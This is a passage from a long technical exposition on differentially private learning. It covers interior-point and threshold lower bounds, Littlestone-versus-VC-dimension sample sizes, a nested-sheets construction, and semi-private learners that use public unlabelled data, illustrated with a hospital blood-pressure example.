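| Beimel and colleagues, 2013 | 8^(log* N) | 32,768 |
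| Bun, Nissim and colleagues, 2015 | 2^(log* N) | 32 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | (log* N)^1.5 | 11 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | log* N | 5 |

The 2015 algorithm reverses the lower-bound construction. It pairs up the values at random and replaces each pair with the number of leading binary digits the two share, which turns 64-bit values into numbers from 0 to 64. It solves the interior point problem recursively on these much smaller numbers to get an answer z. Then it privately picks a string of z + 1 digits that many of the original values begin with. Some values begin with this string and some do not, so either the smallest or the largest number that begins with it is an interior point, and the algorithm uses a noisy count to choose between them. Each value belongs to one pair, so replacing a value changes only one shared length. But pairing halves the number of records at each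 of the log* N levels, which produces the factor 2^(log* N).

Kaplan and colleagues avoid the halving. Their algorithm, TreeLog, arranges the possible values as the leaves of a binary tree and picks one path down from the root. It replaces each data point with the depth at which it leaves the path. Each level of recursion discards only a few records: the smallest, the largest and those that stay on the path longest. However, if every level adds to the privacy loss, each must be about √(log* N) times more private than the whole algorithm. Each level must then discard that many times more records, so the total over all levels grows as (log* N)^1.5.

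Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) removed this extra factor in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*. Each record is discarded only once, so ideally it would add to the privacy loss only once. But taking one record out of the data can change every slice the algorithm discards. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the algorithm discards them in slices of ten. Without the 1, the first slice runs from 2 to 11, the next from 12 to 21, and so on. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the size of each slice slightly random. If the first slice then happens to contain nine records instead of ten, the later slices are the same as before. They prove that with this noise the total privacy loss does not grow with the number of slices, apart from a contribution to δ. The algorithm then discards about log(1/δ)/ε records per level, and the total matches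 the lower bound up to smaller factors.

This does not settle every problem that resembles thresholds. A natural score for a candidate interior point is the number of data points above it or below it, whichever is smaller. If two candidates have at least a certain score, so does everything between them. Scores with this property are called quasi-concave. Cohen and colleagues show that optimising an arbitrary quasi-concave score has an unavoidable error of about 2^(log* T) for T candidates. This was a setback for linear rules, because the known private learners for them relied on such optimisation. *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025) notes that the lower bound for linear rules in d dimensions is only of order d + log*|X|. According to *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (2026), the 2025 paper avoids the obstacle for geometric problems by approximating the score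 from subsamples.

### What log-star means in practice

For 2^64 possible readings, log-star is 5, since repeated logarithms give 64, 6, about 2.6, about 1.4 and about 0.5. The recursive proof gives an even weaker bound once its constants are included. It shows that two records are not enough for 2,500 values, but it rules out three records only when the number of values has at least 5,753 digits. For 64-bit readings, it therefore rules out only samples of one or two patients.

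Bun, Nissim and colleagues observe that for reasonable parameters log(1/δ) is larger than log* N in the upper bound. An algorithm with a better asymptotic bound can also need more data in practice. To find an interior point among 64-bit values with ε = 0.1 and failure probability 0.05, the exponential mechanism needs about 1,900 records, while the guarantee for the 2015 algorithm, with δ = 10⁻⁶, starts at about 650 million. The constants in that guarantee are not tuned, but the table shows that there is little to gain from improving on log₂ N, which is only 64. The lower bound matters more for rules that require each of ℓ measurements to pass its own threshold. A proper learner for these rules needs on the order of ℓ·log* N examples, which can be far more than log(1/δ).

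When the range is unlimited, even a much easier task than the interior point problem has no private solution. Bun, Nissim and colleagues prove that, for any number of records, no private algorithm can take a list of whole numbers with no upper limit and reliably output a whole number at least as large as the smallest of them. The lists on which an algorithm fails must depend on the algorithm, because for any fixed distribution over lists, an algorithm that always outputs the same large enough number succeeds on almost every list drawn from it.

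If a hospital rounds blood pressure to whole numbers from 0 to 300, the exponential mechanism can find an interior point with about 350 records. This does not contradict the theorem that thresholds on the real line cannot be learned under approximate differential privacy, because rounding fails on some populations. If most patients' readings lay between 140 and 141 and the true cut-off were somewhere among them, no rule on the rounded readings could predict well. A finer grid would fail in the same way on a population concentrated in a narrower range. A doctor can dismiss such populations as absurd for blood pressure, but only by using knowledge of the input distribution, which the theorem does not assume the learner has.

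## How many private examples a class of small VC dimension can need

Every class of finite Littlestone dimension d has an approximately private learner. The general lower bound is of order log* d, which leaves open whether some classes need far more examples. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) posed this question to the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in *Invited Open Problem*. Any class that a computer can represent is finite, so the exponential mechanism can learn it privately with at most on the order of log|H| examples, while a learner without privacy may need far fewer. This gap is sometimes unavoidable in online learning, but there was no evidence that the same is true of private learning.

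Besides thresholds and linear rules, Feldman and Xiao list other natural classes whose Littlestone dimension is much larger than their VC dimension. For example, rules that classify points as positive inside a ball in k-dimensional space, with b-bit coordinates, have VC dimension k + 1 and Littlestone dimension of order at least b·k².

### Upper bounds in the Littlestone dimension

Bun, Livni and Moran's learner needs a number of examples doubly exponential in the Littlestone dimension d. The general bound fell to about d^6 in 2021. Lyu lowered it to about d^5 in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025), and Moran and Yan lowered it to d·log d in October 2026. For d = 64, ignoring constants and smaller factors, the last three bounds are about 69 billion, one billion and 384.

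Lyu's learner splits the sample into groups and, for each group, keeps the rules that have low error on that group's examples. It builds one predictor per group, giving each input the label whose kept rules have the larger Littlestone dimension. If many groups produce the same predictor, a private vote can publish it. If two groups' predictors disagree at some input, fixing either label there lowers the Littlestone dimension of the rules kept for both groups, which can happen at most d times. At each stage the learner also tightens the error limits slightly, just enough that any rule still kept for one group met the previous stage's limit on every group's examples. Each group therefore benefits from the others' data.

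### Choosing from a list that depends on the data

Moran and Yan start instead from the exponential mechanism, which needs a finite list of rules fixed in advance. An infinite class may have no suitable list. One can build a short list from the sample, but it may include a rule only because of one patient's record, and publishing that rule would reveal the record. Their structural exponential mechanism makes publishing such a rule very unlikely by favouring simpler rules.

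Linear subspaces are the clearest case. Each rule answers yes exactly on a subspace of dimension at most d, such as a line or a plane through the origin, in a surrounding space of any dimension. The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension both equal d. The learner collects the inputs labelled yes and lists every subspace of dimension at most d that some of them span. It then picks a subspace V from the list with probability proportional to

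exp((ε/2) · (hits(V) − λ·dim V)), with λ = 1 + (2/ε)·ln(8/δ),

where hits(V) is the number of yes inputs in V.

Suppose adding one patient with input u puts a new subspace V on the list. The other yes inputs in V span a subspace W, which is one dimension smaller and was already on the list. V contains only one more input than W, so the penalty for its extra dimension leaves it with at most δ/8 times the weight W had before. Each W gives at most one such V, the span of W and u. The new subspaces together therefore have probability less than δ/4, which the δ in the privacy guarantee covers. The weights of subspaces on the list both before and after the addition change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), as in the ordinary exponential mechanism.

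The penalty costs little accuracy. If the labels follow some subspace, every candidate lies inside it, so the published rule never answers yes wrongly. With probability at least 1 − β/2, the number of yes examples it misses is at most

(2/ε) · (d·ln(16/δ) + d·ln(en/d) + ln(2/β)).

For planes (d = 2), 10,000 examples, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, that is about 112. The number of examples needed grows linearly with d and does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. The best earlier bound was quadratic in d.

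For other classes, an abstract rank replaces the dimension of a subspace. The rank measures how much Littlestone dimension remains after fixing a rule's answers on a few inputs. For point functions on an infinite set, the rule that always answers no has rank 1, because fixing a no at one input still leaves all the other point functions. Each point function has rank 0, because fixing its single yes leaves no other function. The mechanism gives a bonus for higher rank, so it tends to choose the rule that always answers no unless the data strongly favour a particular point.

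General classes need a larger bonus than subspaces do. When a record is removed, as many as (4(d + 1))^t rules can share one replacement whose rank is t higher, whereas for subspaces there was only one. To outweigh them, the bonus per rank must include a term of order log d. There are up to d steps in rank, so the total is of order d·log d. The full bound is of order

(d·log(d/(αεδ)) + log(1/β)) / (αε).

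Some classes also have VC dimension d and need order d examples even without privacy, so no bound in terms of d alone can be much better. A bound in terms of both d and the VC dimension might still be far lower when the VC dimension is small.

### The log-star conjecture

Thresholds need only log-star many examples. Yan (2025), in *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1*, notes that a number of examples polynomial in the VC dimension and log* d is enough for linear rules. Yan conjectures a log-star dependence in general and proves it for every class of VC dimension 1.

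His proof arranges the inputs of a class of VC dimension 1 as a tree. Each rule outputs yes exactly on the path from some input up to the root, after swapping yes and no at some inputs if necessary. For thresholds the tree is a single path, and for point functions every input hangs directly from the root. The depth of the tree is at most of order 2^d, and the log-star of 2^d is only about one more than that of d.

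The learner splits the sample into groups. The labels in each group force the answer to be yes on some inputs, all of which lie on the path of the true rule. The learner records the depth of the deepest such input for each group and privately computes an approximate median of these depths. Only one input at that depth lies on the true path, and about half of the groups force it to be yes. No group forces any other input at that depth to be yes, so a private vote among the groups can find the right one. In Yan's example, one group forces only x₁, on layer 2, and another forces x₁, x₅ and x₇, on layers 2, 3 and 4. The median depth is 3. Layer 3 contains x₄ and x₅, but only x₅ gets a vote, so the learner publishes the rule that answers yes at x₁ and x₅.

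The sample size is of order log* d/(αε), up to logarithmic factors. A proper version, which outputs only rules in the class, adds a term of about 1/(α^2.5·ε). Proper learning therefore never needs many more examples here, whereas under pure privacy it can.

Classes built from several such pieces fit the conjecture too. If the hospital sets a separate blood pressure cut-off for each of k age groups, the resulting class has VC dimension k. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI agents to study the COLT question. The system proved that if the pieces have VC dimension 1 and Littlestone dimensions d₁, …, d_k, the number of private examples needed is about the sum of 1 + log*(dᵢ + 1), up to privacy and logarithmic factors. The lower bound assumes a small δ.

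Stemmer and Tsfadia recount that in October 2026 Dharangutte and Sanyal found classes with the same VC dimension and the same Littlestone dimension whose private sample sizes differ by a polynomial factor. So no formula in these two dimensions alone can give the private sample size of every class to within logarithmic factors. But a number of examples polynomial in the VC dimension and log* d could still have been enough for every class.

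Stemmer and Tsfadia refuted that in November 2026, with constructions and proofs that they first obtained in long exchanges with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For every L ≥ 4, they construct a finite class of VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L for which private learners need on the order of L·log L examples. The bound holds for improper learners and in the realizable case. It assumes that the learner has error at most 1/10 with probability at least 9/10, and that ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1), where n is the number of examples. These requirements are mild, with δ only slightly below 1/n, and learners with stronger guarantees need at least as many examples. For δ = 1/n, the proof still gives a lower bound of order L.

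Moran and Yan's bound is therefore tight up to a constant factor even when the VC dimension is 2. Separate cut-offs for two age groups also have VC dimension 2 and can have arbitrarily large Littlestone dimension, yet about log-star many examples are enough. The two dimensions together do not determine the private sample size even up to a polynomial, and nobody has yet found a quantity that does.

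### Lines on nested sheets

The construction starts with straight lines in the plane, much like Feldman and Xiao's lines on a grid. Each rule labels the points on its line "yes." Both dimensions are 2, and a constant number of private examples is enough to learn the class.

Stemmer and Tsfadia add a second sheet of paper with the same line, shifted vertically by an amount that is part of the unknown rule. An input on the second sheet consists of a point and a claimed shift, and the answer is yes only if the point is on the shifted line and the claimed shift is correct. Suppose the answer is yes for (1, 4) on the first sheet and for (3, 11) with claimed shift 3 on the second. Then the shift is 3, so (1, 4) and (3, 8) both lie on the first line, which determines both lines. Knowing the first line alone gives no information about the shift.

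With more sheets, the line on each sheet is a shifted copy of the line on the sheet before, and an input on sheet j lists the first j − 1 shifts. An adversary in online learning can move up one sheet at a time and force a mistake on each, so the Littlestone dimension grows with the number of sheets. The VC dimension stays at 2. If three examples can all be yes, then yes answers to the one on the highest sheet and either of the others determine the line on that sheet and every sheet below it, and therefore the third answer.

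This version is still easy for a private learner, because every example includes the shifts needed to move its point back to the first sheet. The learner can move all the points there and privately learn one line.

### Hiding the sequence

To prevent this, Stemmer and Tsfadia hide which sheets the examples come from. Each sheet's name is a set of words, and sheets are nested when their names are. In the smallest case, L = 4, each word has 81 letters from an alphabet of 81. The name of a level-1 sheet contains a single word. The name of a level-2 sheet contains 81 words that are identical except at one position. The name of a reference sheet U contains all the words. The hidden sequence consists of a random level-1 sheet and a random level-2 sheet that contains it, and all examples except blank ones come from these two sheets. In general there are m = L − 2 levels F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … ⊂ F_m, and r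 = (m + 1)^4 replaces 81.

Every sheet has a secret tag. The line on sheet B is the line on U plus a shift, which depends on the tags of all the sheets that contain B, including B itself. An input on B comes with a list of all the other tags. This is enough to move a point from B to any sheet inside B, because the two shifts differ only through tags that are on B's list. It is not enough to move the point to a sheet that is not inside B. In the smallest case, an example from level 2 can move to any of 81 one-word sheets, but only one of them belongs to the hidden sequence. (A single public input from a low sheet in the sequence would remove the difficulty, because every example from a higher sheet could then move to it.)

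The VC dimension is still 2 because any three sheets include two for which the smallest sheet containing both also contains the third. For instance, if three words differ only at one position, the level-2 sheet that contains any two of them also contains the third. Otherwise, some two of the words differ in at least two positions, and only U contains both. Two yes examples on such a pair of sheets therefore fix the line on the common sheet, which fixes the line and the list on the third.

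Half of the examples are a fixed blank input labelled no. For each of the others, one picks a level at random, then a horizontal coordinate on that sheet, and computes the height of the line there. The input shows this height with its last binary digit set to 1. The label, which the learner must predict, is yes if that digit was originally 1.

Without privacy, a few examples are enough. The learner takes the highest sheet among its yes examples and moves another yes example's point to it to find the lines on that sheet and all the sheets below. With ten yes examples, on average only about a tenth of the levels lie above that sheet. But this method depends on a single patient's record, as does publishing the lowest positive blood pressure reading.

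### Where privacy enters

A task that looks easier is to name any word on the last sheet, F_m, given only the names of the sheets in the sample. Without privacy, any word on any sampled sheet is a correct answer. Stemmer and Tsfadia prove that a private algorithm needs many examples even for this task.

1. Each word in F_m first appears at exactly one level. Fix a level j and replace every record from F_j with a blank one.

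2. Even an algorithm that knew all the other sheets would face r equally likely choices for F_j. Different choices add different new words, with no overlap. Whatever word the algorithm names, the probability that it first appears at level j is therefore at most 1/r.

3. Now restore the missing records. If there are k of them, group privacy with ε = 1 multiplies this probability by at most e^k and adds at most δ(e^k − 1)/(e − 1).

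4. The number of records from one level averages n/(2m). Averaging over this number and adding up the m levels shows that an algorithm that succeeds with probability 4/5 must satisfy

4/5 ≤ mμ/r + mδ(μ − 1)/(e − 1), where μ = (1 + (e − 1)/(2m))^n.

If δ ≤ 1/n, the right-hand side is below 0.68 whenever n ≤ m/4, so n must be larger than m/4. If δ = n^(−1.1), both terms are small unless μ is at least of order m^0.1, which requires n of order m·log m. Roughly speaking, the sample must contain on the order of log m records from a typical level before a private learner's output can depend on that level.

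For L = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the inequality requires about 1,090 examples, although the VC dimension is 2 and log*(100) is 4. The group privacy step replaces whole records, including the sheet names, so the proof applies only when the inputs are private.

### Getting a word from any accurate predictor

The learner in the theorem can output any function as its predictor, and that function need not contain a sheet name. To connect learning to word-finding, Stemmer and Tsfadia take a list of sheet names, choose all the tags and the line on U at random, and use them to turn each name into a labelled example. They run the private learner on these examples and extract a word from its predictor. Changing one name changes only one example, so the procedure is as private as the learner. If the learner is accurate, the procedure finds a word in F_m with probability at least 0.86, so the bound for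 word-finding applies.

The extraction uses the two parts of each tag, a number called the key and a random line called the adjustment. The shift on sheet B is a sum over all sheets D that contain B. Each D contributes its adjustment multiplied by the total of the keys of the sheets that share no word with D. The key of F_m therefore has no effect on the lines of the hidden sheets, and it appears on none of their lists.

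For each candidate sheet D, the procedure tries every possible key in place of D's own and measures how well the predictor matches the resulting labels on each sheet. It discards D if D's actual key gives the best match on any sheet.

- If D shares no word with F_m, a wrong key changes the lines on the hidden sheets by an amount that involves F_m's adjustment. The predictor contains no information about that adjustment, so under a wrong key it is right only about half the time. On a hidden sheet where the predictor is accurate, the actual key wins, and the procedure discards D.
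- If D is F_m itself, the predictor contains no information about its key. There are about a hundred times as many possible keys as sheets, so the chance that the actual key wins anywhere is below 1%.

So with high probability, F_m survives and every other surviving sheet shares a word with it. Each sheet's name fixes the letters at some positions and leaves the others free. The procedure builds a word by taking, at each position, a letter that some surviving sheet fixes there. Wherever F_m fixes a letter, every other survivor either fixes the same letter or leaves the position free, so the word belongs to F_m.

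### The bound in terms of the size of the class

These classes are enormous. Even for L = 4 there are 81^81 words, a number with 155 digits, and each further level makes the number exponentially larger. The bound L·log L grows only slightly faster than log*|H| as a function of |H|.

Stemmer and Tsfadia therefore construct smaller classes, also of VC dimension 2, that need on the order of log log log|H| examples under the same privacy and accuracy requirements. In these classes each rule corresponds to a single word, each input is a possible last sheet, and the answer is yes if the sheet contains the word. The sheets come from a finite group, whose mixing properties take the place of the test with keys.

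The general upper bound, of order log|H|, is still far higher. For a class with 2^(2^64) rules, log₂|H| is about 1.8 × 10^19, while the triple logarithm is 6. One of the COLT questions, as Zhang and colleagues restate it, is whether increasingly large classes exist that need on the order of log|H| private examples while log|H| grows faster than any polynomial in the VC dimension. By Moran and Yan's bound, such classes would need a Littlestone dimension within a logarithmic factor of log|H|. This condition is not sufficient, since thresholds meet it and need only log-star many examples.

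## Learning from private labelled and public unlabelled examples

The lower bounds so far concern a learner whose only information about the patients comes from records it must protect. A hospital usually has more information, for instance from a public health survey. The survey's unlabelled readings eliminate the need for nearly all the extra records that privacy would otherwise require, even for classes that no private learner can learn without such readings.

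### When the input distribution is known

Suppose first that the hospital knows exactly how blood pressure is distributed among its patients and lacks only the best cut-off. It can list ten candidates, at the 5th percentile, the 15th and so on up to the 95th. If no single reading is common, at most 5% of patients have readings between the best cut-off and the nearest candidate, and only their predictions change if the hospital uses the candidate instead. The exponential mechanism now has ten rules to choose from instead of 2^64, and the logarithm that determines its sample size falls from 44 to 2.3. The list still has ten rules on the real line, where no number of private records was enough before.

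The ten cut-offs form an α-cover of the thresholds with α = 0.05. For a given input distribution, a list of rules is an α-cover of a class if every rule in the class disagrees with some listed rule on at most an α share of the inputs. A cover for one population may be useless for another. For example, if most patients in a second hospital had readings between 140 and 141, all ten cut-offs might lie outside that range.

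For any input distribution, a class of VC dimension d has an α-cover whose size has a logarithm of order d·log(1/α). A learner that knows the distribution can compute such a cover before it sees any records and then choose from it privately. *Private Learning and Sanitization* by Beimel and colleagues contains this observation, and *Private Hypothesis Selection* (2019) gives the sample size for the realizable case as order

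(d·log(1/α) + log(1/β)) / (α²ε).

The learner satisfies pure differential privacy, and neither the number of possible inputs nor the Littlestone dimension appears in the formula.

### The semi-private learner

Few hospitals know their input distribution exactly, but many can get a sample from it. Beimel and colleagues introduced the semi-private learner for situations in which the distribution is no secret but the individual records are. The learner A receives a private sample S of labelled examples and a public sample T. Alon, Bassily and Moran allow T to have labels or not. For unlabelled T, their definition has two conditions:

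1. Accuracy. Take any distribution of labelled examples, draw S from it, and draw T from the same distribution with the labels removed. With probability at least 1 − β, the error of the published rule is within α of that of the best rule in the class.

2. Privacy. For every fixed T, all S and S′ that differ in one record, and every set E of possible outputs, Pr[A(S, T) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′, T) ∈ E] + δ.

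The privacy condition protects both the reading and the label in each private record. It doesn't protect the public sample T, which the learner may publish in full. If a patient appears in both samples, her reading is public, but whether she had a heart attack remains protected because only the private sample contains labels.

The condition covers every T, including one that is highly unusual or made up by an attacker. A bad public sample can therefore make the published rule very inaccurate without weakening the privacy guarantee. The guarantee does require the hospital to obtain T separately, because any readings it copied from its private patients into T would lose their protection.

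If the public examples had labels, about d/α² of them would be enough for ordinary learning, and the hospital would not need its private records. Unlabelled inputs can't replace those records because they don't show who gets a heart attack.

### The algorithm

The algorithm builds a list of rules from the public inputs and uses the private examples only to choose a rule from the list. Beimel and colleagues introduced the construction, and Alon, Bassily and Moran analysed it using covers.

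1. Write down every pattern of yes and no answers that some rule in the class gives on the public inputs.

2. For each pattern, keep one rule from the class that produces it. It does not matter which.

3. Use the exponential mechanism on the private examples to choose a rule from the list.

For a fixed T, the list is also fixed, so changing a private record affects only the exponential mechanism, which satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. The privacy guarantee therefore holds regardless of the quality of the list.

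Accuracy depends on the list being an α-cover. Let u be the number of public inputs. Alon, Bassily and Moran show that the list fails to be an α-cover with probability at most

2 · (2eu/d)^(2d) · e^(−αu/4).

The proof uses a method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis invented for ordinary learning.

1. Every rule in the class agrees on all of T with the listed rule that has the same pattern. The list can therefore fail only if there is a bad pair, two rules that agree on all of T but disagree on more than an α share of the population.

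2. Imagine a second public sample T′ of the same size, which exists only for the proof. If u is at least 8/α, a bad pair disagrees on at least αu/2 inputs in T′ with probability at least 1/2. So the chance that a bad pair exists is at most twice the chance that some two rules agree on all of T and disagree on at least αu/2 inputs in T′.

3. The class may be infinite, but Sauer's lemma limits the patterns it can produce on the 2u inputs in T and T′ to (2eu/d)^d. That leaves at most (2eu/d)^(2d) pairs of patterns to consider.

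4. For each i, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the i-th input of T with the i-th input of T′. The inputs are independent draws, so this does not change any probabilities. For a given pair of patterns, all the disagreements end up in T′ only if every coin that matters lands the right way. With at least αu/2 disagreements, the chance is at most 2^(−αu/2), which is less than e^(−αu/4).

Multiplying these quantities gives the bound. It falls below β once u is of order (d·log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α, which is roughly d/α.

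Building the cover only requires detecting that two rules disagree, which takes fewer public inputs than estimating how much they disagree. A more obvious proof would estimate the disagreement between every pair of rules to within α, which takes about d/α² inputs. Two rules that differ on 10% of patients will probably differ on one of the first twenty or so, but it takes thousands of patients to tell 10% from 9%.

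It remains to count the private examples. Apply the cover bound with α/2 in place of α. The list then contains a rule that agrees with the best rule in the class on all but an α/2 share of inputs, so its error is at most α/2 higher. The private examples have to find a rule within another α/2 of that one. The list has at most (eu/d)^d rules, and the logarithm of this number is of order d·log(1/α) when β is fixed. The sample size of the exponential mechanism from Kasiviswanathan and colleagues then gives order

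(d·log(1/α) + log(1/β)) · max{1/α², 1/(εα)}

private examples. Agnostic learning needs about d/α² examples even without privacy. If ε is at least α, the maximum is 1/α², so privacy costs at most a logarithmic factor. The learner is proper and satisfies pure differential privacy, and it works even if the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

### A list for one target

The hospital has only one set of labels, so it needs a good substitute for only one rule, the best one for those labels. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, use this fact to make do with a smaller public sample. For each pattern of answers on T, their algorithm labels T with those answers, runs an ordinary non-private learner on it, and adds the resulting rule to the list. One of the patterns matches the best rule's answers. For that pattern, the learner is run on a random sample labelled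 by the best rule, so its usual guarantee applies and it outputs a rule close to the best one.

The number of public inputs is therefore the ordinary sample size for the realizable case. With the best known learner, which may output rules outside the class, this is of order (d + log(1/β))/α, which removes the factor of log(1/α). Hopkins, Kane and colleagues could not remove the same factor from the private sample size, and they point out that doing so would require improving on the standard use of the exponential mechanism.

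An α-cover still has an advantage, because a single cover contains a substitute for every rule. Alon, Bassily and Moran note that the same cover can serve different targets as long as the input distribution stays the same. The hospital could build a list of cut-offs from one survey and reuse it for strokes and kidney failure. But the guarantee for the shorter sample holds only for targets chosen without looking at T.

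### Cut-offs on the real line

If blood pressure can be any real number, no private learner for cut-offs succeeds on every population without public data, even under approximate differential privacy. Now suppose the hospital has a public survey, and let α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 1.

We can divide the line into 20 cells that each contain 5% of the patients. The hospital doesn't need to know where the cells are, because they appear only in the calculation. A given cell contains none of the u public readings with probability 0.95^u, so the chance that at least one cell is empty is at most 20 · 0.95^u. For 120 readings this bound is about 0.042. If no cell is empty, a stretch of the line without public readings cannot contain a whole cell, so it overlaps at most two cells and holds less than 10% of the patients. Two cut-offs that agree on every public reading have no public readings between them,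 so they disagree on less than 10% of the patients. The list is therefore a 0.1-cover.

The general inequality requires 820 readings for the same guarantee, because it has to hold for every class of VC dimension 1 and its proof uses loose constants.

A cut-off can give 121 patterns of answers on the 120 public readings: yes for all of them, yes for all but the lowest, and so on down to yes for none. The list needs one cut-off for each pattern, so the hospital can use the 120 readings plus one value above them all. These readings are already public, whereas the method that publishes the lowest reading of anyone with a heart attack uses a patient's private reading as the cut-off.

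The exponential mechanism now uses the n private records to pick a cut-off from the list. The probability that its pick makes over 0.1n more mistakes on these records than the best cut-off in the list is at most 121 · e^(−0.05n). This bound is at most 0.05 for n = 156, so about 160 private records are enough for the selection step.

These figures allow an error of 0.1 from the list and another 0.1 from the selection, for a total of 0.2. Reducing the total to 0.1 requires a finer list. If some cut-off labels every patient correctly, then with 185 public readings there is about a 97.6% chance that at most 2% of patients lie between that cut-off and the next public reading above it. With 340 private records, the published cut-off then mislabels at most 10% of the whole population, with an overall probability of at least 95%. A learner without privacy needs about thirty labelled records for the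 same guarantee.

If no cut-off fits everyone, the number of records needed depends mainly on ordinary statistical estimation rather than privacy. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the error rates of all 121 cut-offs to within 0.05 takes about 1,700 records, whether or not the records must be kept private.

A target-specific list also needs fewer public readings here. If the list's cut-offs are the public readings, it fails for a given target only if no public reading falls among the 10% of patients just above the target. With thirty readings, the chance of this is 0.9^30, about 0.04, by the same calculation as for the lowest-reading method.

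The same approach works for linear rules on ten real-valued measurements, which have VC dimension 11. The general inequality gives about 7,400 public inputs for a 0.1-cover, and the selection step takes about 1,700 private records. However, the list could contain up to 10^36 rules, far too many for a computer to check one by one.

### The packing proof with public inputs

Since the algorithm works for every class of finite VC dimension, the earlier lower bounds cannot hold for semi-private learners. Each of their proofs must contain a step that fails when the learner has public inputs.

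In the packing proof for point functions, everyone in the population for gene variant x carries x, and the private data set D_x consists of n copies of (x, yes). A semi-private learner also receives a public sample T_x, which consists of copies of x. Its accuracy gives

Pr[A(D_x, T_x) = c_x] ≥ 0.9,

where c_x is the rule that answers yes only at x. Group privacy allows the proof to replace D_x with the data set D_z for another variant z, but it leaves the public sample as it was:

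Pr[A(D_z, T_x) = c_x] ≥ 0.9 · e^(−εn).

The original proof then added these probabilities over all x. The total could not exceed 1 because they all came from the same run. Now each x has its own public sample, so the probabilities come from different runs, and their sum can be as large as |X|. The learner could even ignore the private records, read x off the public sample and publish c_x.

In the harder version of the proof, only 2% of patients carry x and the rest share a harmless variant. The packing bound for 64-bit codes, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 was about 10,900 patients. A public sample of 185 codes includes x with probability about 97.6%. The list then has three rules, which answer yes at the common variant, at x, or at some variant outside the sample. About 3,800 private records are enough to choose the right rule with a similar probability. Doubling the code length would double the packing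 bound but leave the 3,800 unchanged.

Beimel and colleagues also prove a packing bound for the class of rules that label exactly k inputs positive, which has VC dimension k. In each population, each of k harmful variants has a share of 5α/k and a harmless variant has the rest. Any two targets in the proof share at most half of their harmful variants, so no rule in the class is accurate for both. A proper learner with pure differential privacy therefore needs on the order of k·log|X|/(αε) examples. With public inputs and ε at most α, the cover algorithm needs about k·log(1/α)/(αε) private examples. Public inputs remove the factor log|X| but not k, because learning k separate variants takes on the order of k examples even without privacy.

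For improper learners, the converse based on representation dimension fails for the same reason. Its proof runs the learner repeatedly on dummy data and collects the outputs into a random list that must work for every distribution. A semi-private learner would need a public sample for each run, and a list built from one population's public sample only has to work for that population.

### Interior points with public inputs

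The proof of the log-star lower bound for thresholds compares data sets that differ in one record. That comparison still works when the learner has public inputs, but another step fails. The proof takes a list of numbers on which no private algorithm can find an interior point and draws the learner's examples from it. A semi-private learner would also need public inputs from the list, which would reveal some of its numbers and violate privacy.

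Any number on the list is an interior point, so publishing the first public input solves the interior point problem. The reduction from learning to this problem no longer gives a private algorithm, because it must use list entries as public inputs, which the learner need not protect. The impossibility result for private algorithms therefore does not apply.

The induction behind that result also requires every record to be private. It limits the chance that an algorithm guesses the next digit of the random number y₀, because only one private record contains that digit. If y₀ were public, the algorithm could output it and match every digit.

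The step fails for ordinary populations too, not just for these contrived lists. For independent draws from a known distribution, publishing the distribution's median is enough, as Bun, Nissim and colleagues observe. A single public reading does almost as well. If it comes from the same population as n private readings, it falls outside their range with probability at most 2/(n + 1). With 39 private readings, it is an interior point at least 95% of the time, even though the algorithm doesn't use the private readings.

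The Ramsey proof, which also covers improper learners, has the same weakness. It moves one patient's reading through a gap and recovers the reading from the change in the published rule. This proof, too, uses the readings in the data set as the population, so a public sample might include the reading that moves. The two runs would then differ in T as well as in S, and the privacy condition does not apply to such pairs of runs.

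### Nested sheets with public inputs

In Stemmer and Tsfadia's construction, the hard task is to find a word on the last of the hidden nested sheets. Any word on any sheet in the sequence is a correct answer, and every non-blank input identifies one of these sheets. A single non-blank public input therefore solves the task without any private data. Half of all inputs are blank, so five public inputs include at least one non-blank input with probability 31/32.

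The lower-bound proof erases all the examples from one level, which leaves r equally likely candidates for the missing sheet, and then uses group privacy to limit the effect of restoring the examples. This argument fails at level i if a public input comes from that level. The public sample still contains the sheet's name, so only one candidate remains, and group privacy does not limit the effect of public examples.

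The public input makes the learning problem easy, as well as the word-finding problem used as a step in the proof. If the public input comes from sheet F_i, its list of tags lets the learner move points between F_i and any sheet inside it. A private example from a higher sheet contains the list needed to move its point down to F_i. The learner can therefore move every private example that isn't blank to F_i. There, each example gives the height of the same line at one coordinate, with the label supplying the missing last digit, and heights at two different coordinates determine the line.

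To protect the private examples, the learner can divide them into groups of five, derive a line from each group that has at least two usable examples, and publish the line that wins a noisy vote, as Feldman and Xiao did for lines on a grid. Anyone can then use the line on F_i and the public list to predict the label of a new example from any sheet in the sequence. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a few hundred private examples are enough for a sequence of any length. Without public inputs, the learner needs at least about 1,090 private examples when L = 100, and this number grows with L.

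### The cost of locating the inputs

With public unlabelled examples, the number of examples needed to learn privately no longer depends on the number of possible inputs or on the Littlestone dimension. It still depends on the VC dimension, as it does without privacy. The extra examples that the lower bounds require beyond the VC dimension are therefore needed to find out where the inputs lie while protecting everyone who supplies one.

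The number of examples again grows with input length if the unlabelled inputs also need protection. *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (2014) describes a private learner that needs a number of labelled examples proportional to the VC dimension, but the number of private unlabelled inputs it needs grows with the number of bits in an input.

Unlabelled data also helps in replicable learning, a neighbouring field. A learner is replicable if two runs on separate samples with the same random coin tosses almost always output exactly the same rule. No replicable learner exists for thresholds on the real line. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) lets the two runs share a pool of unlabelled inputs as well. Up to logarithmic factors, a pool of d/α inputs makes every class of finite VC dimension d replicably learnable, but each run then needs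 about d²/α² labelled examples instead of the usual d/α².

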